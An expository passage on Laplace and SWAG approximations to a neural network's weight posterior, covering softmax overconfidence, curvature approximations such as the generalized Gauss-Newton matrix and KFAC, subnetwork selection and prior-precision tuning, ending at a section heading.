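# Laplace and SWAG approximations to a neural network's weight posterior, and the class probabilities they give

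## From one set of trained weights to a distribution over weights

The Laplace approximation and SWAG are two methods for estimating how much confidence a neural network's predictions deserve. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Each method fits a Gaussian distribution over the weights around that trained solution, then averages the network's predictions over that distribution. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, this gives revised class probabilities. The Laplace approximation dates from the eighteenth century, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues introduced SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019).

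### What a single softmax output leaves out

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as "ship" and "truck". A network trained on it might give "truck" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes.

That number comes out of two steps. For an input $x$ and weights $\theta$, the network first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $f_\theta(x) = (z_1, \dots, z_C)$ for $C$ classes, and they can take any real value. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

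$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_1) + \dots + \exp(z_C)}$$

The output is a point on the probability simplex, the set of all lists of $C$ non-negative numbers that sum to 1. With three classes, logits of 6, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a probability of 0.99 for "truck" means that its logit is much larger than the others under these particular weights.

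The calculation uses no other weights. A second weight setting might classify the training photographs just as well but give "ship" a probability of 0.99 on the house number, and its existence would not change the first network's output. Such settings are probably common. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the data usually leave a modern network underspecified, with many different weight settings that perform well but disagree on new inputs.

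In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 8.87% and recorded its confidence, the probability of its top class. Mean confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on images of house numbers. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

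They also proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough factor pushes the confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. ReLU units replace negative values with zero, so the network is piecewise linear. Once the factor is large enough, the scaled input stays inside one linear piece, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the factor. For their CIFAR-10 network and random-noise inputs, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was only 8.1.

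This theorem has limited relevance to real images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the scaled inputs are mostly not valid images, because pixel values have an upper limit. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues more broadly that intuitions from two-dimensional pictures of the problem do not carry over to deep networks on images. In the house-number figures, confidence did drop on the unfamiliar images, so it carries some information, but it dropped too little to separate them from familiar ones.

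High confidence also matters in practice on familiar inputs. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier whose median top-class probability exceeds 0.99999. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that a deployed system that automatically accepts confident predictions will also accept confident errors without flagging them.

### Training as a search for the peak of a posterior

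Bayes' rule offers a way to keep the other weight settings in play. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. If the $N$ training examples are independent, the likelihood is a product of softmax probabilities, one per example, each for the correct class $y_n$. Combining the two gives the weight posterior:

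$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

If two weight settings have equal prior density and fit the training labels equally well, they have equal posterior density, even if they predict different classes for an image outside the training set, such as a photo of a house number.

Standard training already uses both ingredients, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) set out in *Laplace Redux*. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\gamma^2$ for every weight. Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior turns the product into a sum:

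$$-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\|\theta\|^2}_{\text{weight decay}} + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for classifiers. The second is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Minimising their sum maximises the posterior density, and the weights at the maximum are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A larger prior precision, $1/\gamma^2$, pulls the weights more strongly towards zero and narrows the posterior.

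Training code usually averages the cross-entropy over examples instead of summing it, which changes the prior that a given weight decay implies. If the code minimises the average plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, multiplying this objective by the number of training examples $N$ recovers the summed loss and gives a prior precision of $N\lambda$. With 50,000 training images and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the precision is 25, so each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.2.

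In practice, training matches maximizing the posterior less closely than the algebra suggests. The loss of a deep network has many minima, so training reaches a local peak of the posterior at best. Maddox and colleagues note that weight decay equals the explicit quadratic penalty under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With momentum, which most training runs use, the implied prior is vaguer.

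### The predictive integral

The posterior leads to a different way of predicting. Instead of using the class probabilities from one weight setting, one averages the class probabilities from all of them, each weighted by its posterior density:

$$\bar p_c(x) = \int \mathrm{softmax}_c\big(f_\theta(x)\big)\; p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

Here $\mathrm{softmax}_c$ is the softmax output for class $c$, and $\bar p_c(x)$ is its average over the posterior. The averages for all the classes make up the predictive distribution. Suppose, unrealistically, that only three weight settings had any posterior probability, a third each, and that they gave "truck" probabilities of 0.99, 0.30 and 0.06 for an image of a house number. The predictive probability of "truck" would be their average, 0.45.

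Predicting with the MAP estimate amounts to replacing the posterior with a spike at a single point. Wilson and Izmailov note that averaging over the posterior instead changes almost nothing if the posterior is sharply peaked and predictions barely vary across the peak. They expect averaging to make a large difference for modern networks because so many weight settings are compatible with the data.

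Nobody can compute the integral for a network of realistic size. It has no closed form, because the network's output depends on its weights through many layers of nonlinear functions. Numerical integration is infeasible because there are too many dimensions. The ResNet-18 that Gogulapati (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 in *ShiftGuard* has 11,173,962 weights, and it is a small image classifier by current standards. The number of points in a grid with just two values per weight would have more than three million digits, and each point would require a pass over the whole training set. The constant $Z$ is an integral over the same space, so we cannot compute even the posterior density at a single known point.

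Sampling avoids the grid. Given $S$ weight settings $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ drawn from the posterior, the average of their class probabilities approximates the integral:

$$\bar p_c(x) \approx \frac{\mathrm{softmax}_c\big(f_{\theta_1}(x)\big) + \dots + \mathrm{softmax}_c\big(f_{\theta_S}(x)\big)}{S}$$

The difficulty is then drawing the samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, long the reference method for small networks, does not require $Z$, but it requires gradients over the full training set at every step. Maddox and colleagues consider this intractable for modern networks.

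### Why a Gaussian around the trained solution

A Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, removes most of these obstacles. Its normalising constant has a simple formula, and sampling from it requires only random numbers and a square root of $\Sigma$. Training already gives a good value for $\mu$, or one close to it. The remaining choice is $\Sigma$, which sets how much each weight varies and which weights vary together. The Laplace approximation computes $\Sigma$ from the curvature of the loss, and SWAG estimates it from the scatter of weights saved as training continues.

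Wilson and Izmailov think that even a crude Gaussian will usually be better than a point mass at one set of weights. That seems plausible, but it isn't guaranteed. A Gaussian that is too wide in some direction will average in networks that fit the training data badly, which can make the predictions worse.

A Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't capture all the peaks that a deep network's posterior can have. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied a simplified setting in which the predictive distribution has an exact form. They found distinct weight settings with low training error that produced separate peaks in the predictive distribution.

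A full covariance matrix would also take too much memory. For the ResNet-18 above, it would have about 125 trillion entries, or roughly 500 terabytes at four bytes each, and half that if only one copy of each symmetric pair is stored. Any usable version of either method therefore has to restrict the Gaussian to some of the weights or store the covariance in a compressed form.

### From the Gaussian to a prediction

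Once the Gaussian is in place, both methods go through the same sequence for each input:

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma) \;\longrightarrow\; z = f_\theta(x) \;\longrightarrow\; p = \mathrm{softmax}(z) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[p]$$

Random weights produce random logits, which the softmax turns into a random vector of class probabilities. The prediction is the average of these vectors. Each step can introduce error. The Gaussian may fit the posterior poorly, and the distribution over logits may itself need an approximation. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) explains that the average has no closed form even when the logits are exactly Gaussian.

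The averaging has to come after the softmax. If two equally weighted networks give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 to the same class in a two-class problem, the average probability is 0.745. Averaging their logits and then applying softmax gives about 0.91.

The third stage of the sequence yields a distribution over class-probability vectors, known as a second-order distribution. The fourth stage takes the mean of this distribution, which is the predictive distribution, and so loses information. For example, two images in a two-class problem can have the same predictive distribution, 0.5 and 0.5, but second-order distributions that don't overlap. This happens if every weight setting gives 0.5 to each class on the first image, while on the second, half of the weight settings give 0.99 to one class and half give 0.99 to the other.

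The two images illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data, as with a smudged digit that could equally be a 1 or a 7. It would remain even for someone who knew the true class probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the part that should shrink with more training data. The first image has only aleatoric uncertainty, and the second has mostly epistemic uncertainty. A single softmax output can express only aleatoric uncertainty, because it comes from one setting of the weights. Measuring an additional feature of the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too, so the boundary between the two kinds is less firm than these definitions suggest.

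### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so comparisons of these methods also use other measures. Three are common in the literature.

- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$ over the test set, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. Lower is better, and confident errors are expensive: a correct class left with 0.01 costs 4.6, and one left with 0.5 costs 0.7.
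- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Gogulapati, for instance, uses 15 groups of equal width. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that always gives 0.1 to each of ten equally common classes has an ECE of zero.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

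Papers use AUROC for two different tasks, and scores on one can't be compared with scores on the other. The first task is separating a network's errors from its correct predictions, and Gogulapati obtained 0.923 on it using ordinary softmax confidence. The second is separating familiar inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 0.850 on this task with house numbers as the OOD inputs. Both figures come from single weight settings, so a Gaussian over the weights has to improve on a baseline that already does fairly well.

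### In what sense the methods are post-hoc

The Laplace approximation is fully post-hoc, meaning that it works on a network that has already been trained. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and adds a covariance around them. Daxberger and colleagues point out that this is possible even for a network downloaded off the shelf. The method still needs data, because the curvature of the loss is a sum over training examples.

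SWAG is post-hoc in a weaker sense. It can start from a trained network, but it then runs further SGD steps at a constant learning rate and collects the weights along the way. Its Gaussian is centred on the mean of those collected weights, which generally differs from the original solution. Any change in accuracy or calibration may therefore come from the new centre or from the covariance. The Laplace approximation keeps the original weights as its centre, and the result depends on how well the curvature there describes the posterior around them.

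## The Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted to the curvature of the loss

The Laplace approximation gets its covariance from the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. The Gaussian should be narrow in directions where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, because the posterior density falls quickly there, and wide in directions where the loss barely changes.

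### From a Taylor expansion to a Gaussian

Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the summed cross-entropy plus the weight-decay penalty, so that the posterior is proportional to $\exp(-\mathcal{L}(\theta))$. A second-order Taylor expansion around the MAP estimate $\hat\theta$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) + g^\top(\theta - \hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

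Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $\hat\theta$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature in every direction. At a minimum the gradient is zero and the middle term vanishes. Changing the sign and taking the exponential then leaves

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta - \hat\theta)\right)$$

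This is the density of a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, so the Hessian is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. The same expansion approximates the intractable constant $Z$ by a Gaussian integral with a closed form, which is useful for tuning the prior.

The technique goes back to a memoir Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. MacKay applied it to shallow neural networks in 1992. In 2018, Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and David Barber extended it to deep networks using KFAC, a compressed form of the curvature explained below.

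### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$. Ten observations all have the input $x = 1$, and eight of them are positive. The model gives a positive label the probability $\sigma(w) = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$, which is the softmax of the two logits $w$ and 0. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -8\log\sigma(w) - 2\log(1 - \sigma(w)) + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

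Its derivative, $10\,\sigma(w) - 8 + w$, is zero at the MAP estimate, about $w = 0.897$. The predicted probability there is 0.71, below the observed frequency of 0.8, because the prior pulls the weight towards zero. The second derivative is $10\,\sigma(w)(1 - \sigma(w)) + 1$, which is about 3.06 at the MAP estimate, with 2.06 coming from the data and 1 from the prior. The posterior variance is $1/3.06$, about 0.327, and the standard deviation is about 0.57.

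The exact posterior is slightly lopsided. Its density is 17.0% of the peak value two standard deviations above the peak and 11.5% two standard deviations below. The Gaussian's density is 13.5% of its peak value on both sides. With a hundred observations in the same proportion, the variance would fall to about 0.056.

### When training stops short of a minimum

Training a deep network rarely ends exactly at a minimum, so the gradient term is usually not quite zero. If $H$ is positive definite, completing the square still gives a Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}$, but its mean moves from $\theta_0$, where training stopped, to $\theta_0 - H^{-1}g$, the minimum of the fitted quadratic. If training in the one-weight example had stopped at 0.5, the gradient of $-1.28$ and the curvature of 3.35 would give a mean of 0.881 and a variance of 0.299. Both are close to the values at the true minimum.

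The simpler, standard practice is to drop the gradient term and leave the Gaussian centred on the trained weights, which in the example would be at 0.5. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, tried a more careful correction. They replaced the network with its first-order expansion in the weights, minimised the loss of that simpler model, and fitted the Gaussian at the minimum. This loss is convex, so the optimisation is reliable. The correction could improve results in small experiments, but it required more computation, and they left it out of the large ones.

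### Why the exact Hessian fails in deep networks

The exact Hessian is as large as the full covariance matrix. More fundamentally, it may not define a Gaussian at all. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction in weight space, and a Gaussian needs all of them to be positive. Maddox and colleagues estimated that the eigenvalues for a PreResNet-164, a 164-layer image classifier trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, ranged from $-272$ to 3580.

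Along the direction with eigenvalue $-272$, the formula gives a variance of $-1/272$, which is meaningless. The quadratic curves downwards there, so the supposed density grows without limit away from the trained weights. A negative eigenvalue also shows that training had not reached a local minimum. The prior adds its precision to every eigenvalue, but a precision of 25, as in the earlier weight-decay example, would only raise $-272$ to $-247$. If $-272$ was measured on the average loss instead of the sum, the prior's precision falls short by far more.

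### The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix

The usual remedy is to keep only the part of the Hessian that cannot be negative. By the chain rule, the cross-entropy $\ell_n$ of training example $n$ has the Hessian

$$\nabla^2 \ell_n = J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n + \sum_{c=1}^{C} (p_{n,c} - y_{n,c})\, \nabla^2 z_c(x_n)$$

The Jacobian $J_n$ contains the derivatives of the $C$ logits with respect to all the weights. The matrix $\Lambda_n = \mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^\top$ is the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. In the last term, $y_{n,c}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the residual $p_{n,c} - y_{n,c}$ is the gap between the predicted probability and the label.

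$\Lambda_n$ is also the covariance matrix of a random label drawn with probabilities $p_n$. It therefore has no negative eigenvalues, and neither does $J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n$. Any negative curvature must come from the residual term, which is also the expensive one, since it needs second derivatives of the network. Dropping it and summing over the training set gives the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) and a usable covariance:

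$$G = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n, \qquad \Sigma = \left(G + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} I\right)^{-1}$$

Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) point out in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* that this kind of covariance is positive definite at any setting of the weights. This is useful in practice because exact MAP estimates are hard to reach.

Immer and colleagues discuss two conditions that would each make the dropped term exactly zero. One is that every residual is zero, which would require a perfect fit to the training labels. They consider this unrealistic, and also undesirable because it is a sign of overfitting. Small but nonzero residuals help less in classification than one might expect, because the retained term shrinks along with them. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the residual is 0.001, but the curvature with respect to the logit,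 $p(1-p)$, is also about 0.001.

The other condition is that the logits are linear in the weights. This holds in the one-weight example, where the GGN and the Hessian of the cross-entropy are both 2.06. It doesn't hold in a deep network, so Immer and colleagues treat the GGN as the curvature of a linearised network. This view affects how one should make predictions.

The GGN also has zero curvature in many directions. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so one example with ten classes can contribute curvature in at most nine directions. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 can therefore contribute curvature in at most 450,000 directions, while a ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights. In at least 95% of directions, the posterior variance equals the prior variance.

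### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher

The Fisher information matrix gives the same curvature by another route. It uses only first derivatives of the log-probability, for labels $\hat y$ drawn from the network's own predictions:

$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_n}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(\hat y \mid x_n, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log p(\hat y \mid x_n, \theta)^\top\right]$$

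For a softmax classifier, the gradient inside the expectation is $J_n^\top(\hat y - p_n)$, where $\hat y$ is the one-hot vector for the drawn class. The covariance of $\hat y$ is $\Lambda_n$, so the expectation equals $J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n$ and the Fisher matrix equals the GGN. Daxberger and colleagues use the two names interchangeably. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) explains the connection in detail.

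The empirical Fisher looks almost the same but uses the actual training labels in place of the drawn ones. In the one-weight example it sums the squared residuals, $8 \times 0.29^2 + 2 \times 0.71^2$, which gives about 1.68 instead of 2.06. The two values would agree if the predicted probability matched the observed frequency of 0.8.

The gap between the GGN and the empirical Fisher can be much bigger in an overfitted network. Suppose a two-class network gives every training label a probability of 0.99. Each example then enters the GGN with a factor of $0.99 \times 0.01$, about 0.01, but enters the empirical Fisher with a factor of $0.01^2$, or 0.0001. A Gaussian based on the empirical Fisher could therefore be far too wide.

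*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) concludes that the empirical Fisher is not guaranteed to capture any useful second-order information, and that the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) still lists the empirical Fisher as a common choice alongside the GGN, though it uses the GGN.

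### Compressing the curvature

The GGN is as large as the exact Hessian, so most versions of the method store only part of it. For example, a linear layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs has 5,120 weights, excluding biases, so its full GGN has 5,120², or about 26 million, entries.

| Structure | What it stores for this layer | Entries | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The curvature for every pair of weights | 26,214,400 | Nothing within the layer |
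| Diagonal | One curvature per weight | 5,120 | All interactions between weights |
| KFAC | One 512 × 512 matrix and one 10 × 10 matrix | 262,244 | Interactions between layers, and the link between a layer's inputs and its output gradients |
| Low-rank, 20 directions | 20 directions and their curvatures | 102,420 | Curvature in all other directions |

#### Diagonal

The diagonal version treats the weights as independent. Suppose the loss depends mainly on the sum of two weights, so that their precision matrix has 10 on the diagonal and 9 off the diagonal. The exact variance of each weight is about 0.53. Inverting only the diagonal gives 0.1, which is the variance a weight would have if the other one were known.

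The variance of 0.1 is too large along the direction in which the two weights rise together, where the correct variance is about 0.05, so sampled networks will fit the training data worse than they should. It is far too small along the direction in which one weight rises as the other falls, where the correct variance is 1.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters to model interactions between weights. They also disagree about MacKay's 1992 work. Maddox and colleagues write that MacKay used a diagonal approximation to save computation, while Daxberger and colleagues write that he recommended against one. In 2020 Farquhar, Smith and Gal argued that assuming independence between weights is not very restrictive in deep networks. Results in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2020) seem to contradict this, since methods that model interactions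 between weights outperformed diagonal ones.

#### KFAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) keeps interactions within a layer and drops those between layers. It relies on a property of linear layers: the gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is the product $a_j g_i$, where $a_j$ is the value of the input and $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood at the output. The Fisher matrix for the layer averages products of four such numbers. KFAC averages the inputs and the gradients separately:

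$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[g g^\top] = A \otimes B$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. The inverse of $A \otimes B$ is $A^{-1} \otimes B^{-1}$, so the computer only needs to invert a 512 × 512 matrix and a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix.

Multiplying the separate averages is accurate only if inputs and gradients are unrelated. Suppose half of the images have a squared input of 4 and a squared gradient of 0.01, because the network classifies them confidently, and the other half have a squared input of 0 and a squared gradient of 0.25. The average of the product is 0.02, but the product of the averages is $2 \times 0.13 = 0.26$, thirteen times as large.

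Adding the prior to $A \otimes B$ adds a multiple of the identity, and the sum is no longer a Kronecker product. A common workaround adds the square root of the prior precision to the diagonal of each factor instead. For factor eigenvalues of 4 and 0.25 and a prior precision of 1, the correct posterior precision is $4 \times 0.25 + 1 = 2$, but the workaround gives $5 \times 1.25 = 6.25$, which makes the variance less than a third of its correct value. Immer and colleagues avoid this error by computing the eigenvalues of both factors and adding the prior precision to their products.

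#### Low-rank

Low-rank versions keep the directions of greatest curvature. Iterative methods such as the Lanczos algorithm can find these directions by repeatedly multiplying the GGN by vectors, without storing the matrix. The low-rank version in Weber and colleagues' software gives the remaining directions the prior variance. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) gives them no variance, so the weights can vary only within the retained directions.

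That second choice is awkward because the directions of greatest curvature have the smallest posterior variance. Edeling and Coveney increased the number of directions until nominal 90% intervals contained at least 90% of held-out values. On a small regression problem with 50 training points and 2,701 weights, the standard posterior needed 31 directions. With 1,000 points it needed 43, and the predictions became markedly worse. On a concrete-strength dataset, with a network of about a million weights, the intervals still covered only about 60% of held-out values at the limit of 50 directions.

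Their alternative uses the average loss instead of the summed loss, and it needed only two directions on the first problem and three on the second. Averaging in effect counts the whole training set as a single observation. In the one-weight example, this would raise the variance from 0.327 to about 0.83, and collecting more data would not reduce it. So although the intervals may be well calibrated, the Gaussian no longer approximates the weight posterior that Bayes' rule defines.

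### Treating only the last layer as uncertain

Fitting the Gaussian to fewer weights also saves memory. Last-layer Laplace fits it only to the weights of the final linear layer and keeps the earlier layers fixed at their trained values. The earlier layers then act as a fixed function that turns each image into a list of features, which the final layer turns into logits.

Because the logits are linear in the final layer's weights, the residual term disappears and the GGN is the exact Hessian for those weights, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, the final layer of a ResNet-18 has the dimensions used in the table above, and the full matrix takes only about 105 megabytes at four bytes per entry. With 1,000 classes it would take about a terabyte, so KFAC becomes useful again. Daxberger and colleagues made last-layer Laplace with KFAC the default in their `laplace` software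 library.

However, the method ignores all uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers map two very different images to the same features, the method assigns both images the same uncertainty, even if one is unlike anything in the training set.

### Choosing a subnetwork

Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed selecting a small set of weights from anywhere in the network, fitting a full-covariance Gaussian to them, and fixing the rest at their MAP values. On a toy regression problem with a gap in the inputs, this method preserved more of the full network's uncertainty inside the gap than a diagonal Gaussian or a last-layer one. For a ResNet-18, the largest set they could handle had 42,438 weights, or 0.38% of the total, and its covariance matrix took up about 7.2 gigabytes.

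They chose the weights to minimise a distance between the subnetwork posterior and the full one. Comparing all possible subsets is infeasible, so they treated the weights as independent for this step only. The rule is then to keep the weights with the largest posterior variances.

On the ResNet-18, the rule failed when Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the variances with diagonal Laplace. It picked weights whose gradients were zero on every training image because they fed into "dead" ReLU units that never became active. The data don't constrain such a weight, so its variance stays as large as it was under the prior, but the weight has little effect on the network's output. The researchers switched to estimating the variances with SWAG, which ignores weights with zero training gradients. The selected subnetworks then did substantially better than random ones.

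In *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) analysed the selection problem mathematically. They measured a subnetwork's quality by the variance of the network's output under the linearised model, $g^\top \Sigma\, g$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. They proved that every subnetwork understates the average variance given by the full Laplace approximation, and that adding weights to a subnetwork never increases the shortfall. This is because fixing some weights amounts to assuming that their values are known, and knowing some variables of a Gaussian never increases the variance of the others.

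The theorem assumes that the prior stays the same, but Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues lowered the prior precision in proportion to the size of the subnetwork, which widens the Gaussian and offsets some of the loss.

Raha and colleagues' own rule, Gradient-Laplace, keeps the weights with the largest average squared gradients. With equal priors, this is nearly the opposite of keeping the weights with the largest variances, since a large gradient means high curvature and a small variance. The rule can still be right, because a weight's effect on the output variance depends on its gradient as well as its own variance. Take a regression with independent weights, 1,000 observations, unit noise and a prior precision of 1. A weight with a squared gradient of 1 has a posterior variance of about 0.001 and adds about 0.001 to the variance of the output. A weight with a squared gradient of 0.0001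 has a posterior variance of about 0.91 but adds only about 0.00009, an eleventh as much.

Raha and colleagues proved that, under demanding conditions, Gradient-Laplace becomes the best possible choice of a given size as the data grow, and selecting the weights with the smallest diagonal curvatures becomes the worst. The weights must interact in a highly symmetric way, and $\sqrt{k^3 \log p / N}$ must approach zero, where $k$ is the number of weights kept, $p$ the total number and $N$ the number of training examples. In their largest regression test, with 98,801 weights and 463,715 training examples, this quantity is already about 1.8 for the smallest subnetwork, which had 50 weights.

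A second rule, Greedy-Laplace, accounts for interactions. It starts with twice as many candidates as it needs, chosen by Gradient-Laplace. It then repeatedly selects the candidate with the largest diagonal entry in the precision matrix and updates the matrix for the remaining candidates after each choice.

In experiments, both rules came much closer to the full Laplace variances than the older selection rules did. This held for a ResNet-110 with 1.7 million weights on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where Greedy-Laplace was clearly the closest, and for smaller networks on all ten classes. The "full" approximation in the image tests used the curvature from at most 2,000 training images. The comparison also used the diagonal-Laplace form of the largest-variance rule. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues had already replaced that form with SWAG-based selection for their ResNet-18, so the experiments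 don't show how the new rules compare with the SWAG-based version.

Raha and colleagues also ran a simulated decision task to test whether the approximations were useful, as well as close to the full Laplace approximation. An agent repeatedly chose among five options, one of which occasionally gave a very large reward, and the score was the total reward missed. With 500 of the network's 11,001 weights, the missed reward was about 8,200 for Gradient-Laplace and 8,600 for Greedy-Laplace, compared with 30,300 for last-layer Laplace and 33,800 for the largest-variance rule. With 100 weights, it was about 21,600 for Greedy-Laplace but 38,200 for Gradient-Laplace, which was no better than the 35,300 from using the last 100 weights in the network. The standard errors with 100 weights were between about 5,900 and 7,600.

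## Choosing the prior precision, and why rescaling the weights changes the answer

The Laplace covariance $(G + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} I)^{-1}$ depends on the prior precision $1/\gamma^2$, written $\tau$ from here on, which the curvature does not determine. In a large network, most of the Gaussian's width depends on $\tau$.

### What the prior precision controls

Along an eigenvector of the GGN with curvature $g$, the posterior variance is $1/(g + \tau)$. Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 10 lowers the variance by about 1% if $g$ is 1,000, but from 1 to 0.1 if $g$ is zero. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $g$ is zero in at least 95% of directions.

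Moving the weights along these free directions barely changes the logits on the training images but can change them a lot on other images. The prior precision therefore has a large effect on how uncertain the network appears on unfamiliar inputs. Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026), in *σTransfer*, point out that with linearised predictions, changing $\tau$ changes the spread of the logits but not their mean. A very large $\tau$ shrinks the Gaussian onto the trained weights and recovers the original softmax output. A very small $\tau$ spreads the logits so widely that the averaged probabilities carry little information about the class.

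### Why the weight decay is rarely reused

Training with weight decay already implies a prior precision $\tau$, and a strict Bayesian would keep it. Daxberger and colleagues instead treat training and fitting the Gaussian as separate steps that can use different values. One reason is that people choose weight decay to make a single set of weights accurate, and a value chosen that way is a poor guide to how wide the distribution around those weights should be. Tuning $\tau$ separately can also offset errors in the curvature estimate, such as those from KFAC.

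The prior precision implied by the weight decay can be far from the one that maximises the marginal likelihood. In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Shivam Pal and Piyush Rai trained a small network on the 60,000 clothing photographs of Fashion-MNIST with a weight decay of 0.0001, which implies a prior precision of about 6 by the conversion given earlier. Maximising the marginal likelihood after training, on versions of the network rescaled as described below, gave values between about 159 and 211. The maximising value also varies between datasets. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) found values of 18.9 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 32.7 for Fashion-MNIST and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

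The trained weights are at best the peak of the posterior under the prior used in training. Increasing the prior precision $\tau$ afterwards would move that peak towards zero, but standard practice keeps the Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

### Tuning on held-out data

The most direct method is to try several values of $\tau$ and keep the one that gives the validation labels the highest log-likelihood. This scores the predictions the network will actually make, so it can partly compensate for a poor curvature estimate or a poor approximation in a later step. It needs held-out labels and a new posterior for each candidate value. Bergna and colleagues note that for models with billions of parameters, this search can take more computation than the rest of the Laplace approximation.

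Validation data also resemble the training data, so they give little information about the free directions. Daxberger and colleagues report that Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig found in 2020 that this kind of tuning tends to leave the network overconfident on outliers. To counter this, they added a term that rewards high entropy, meaning spread-out class probabilities, on a set of outlier images. This requires choosing the outliers in advance and deciding how much weight to give the term.

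### Tuning by the marginal likelihood

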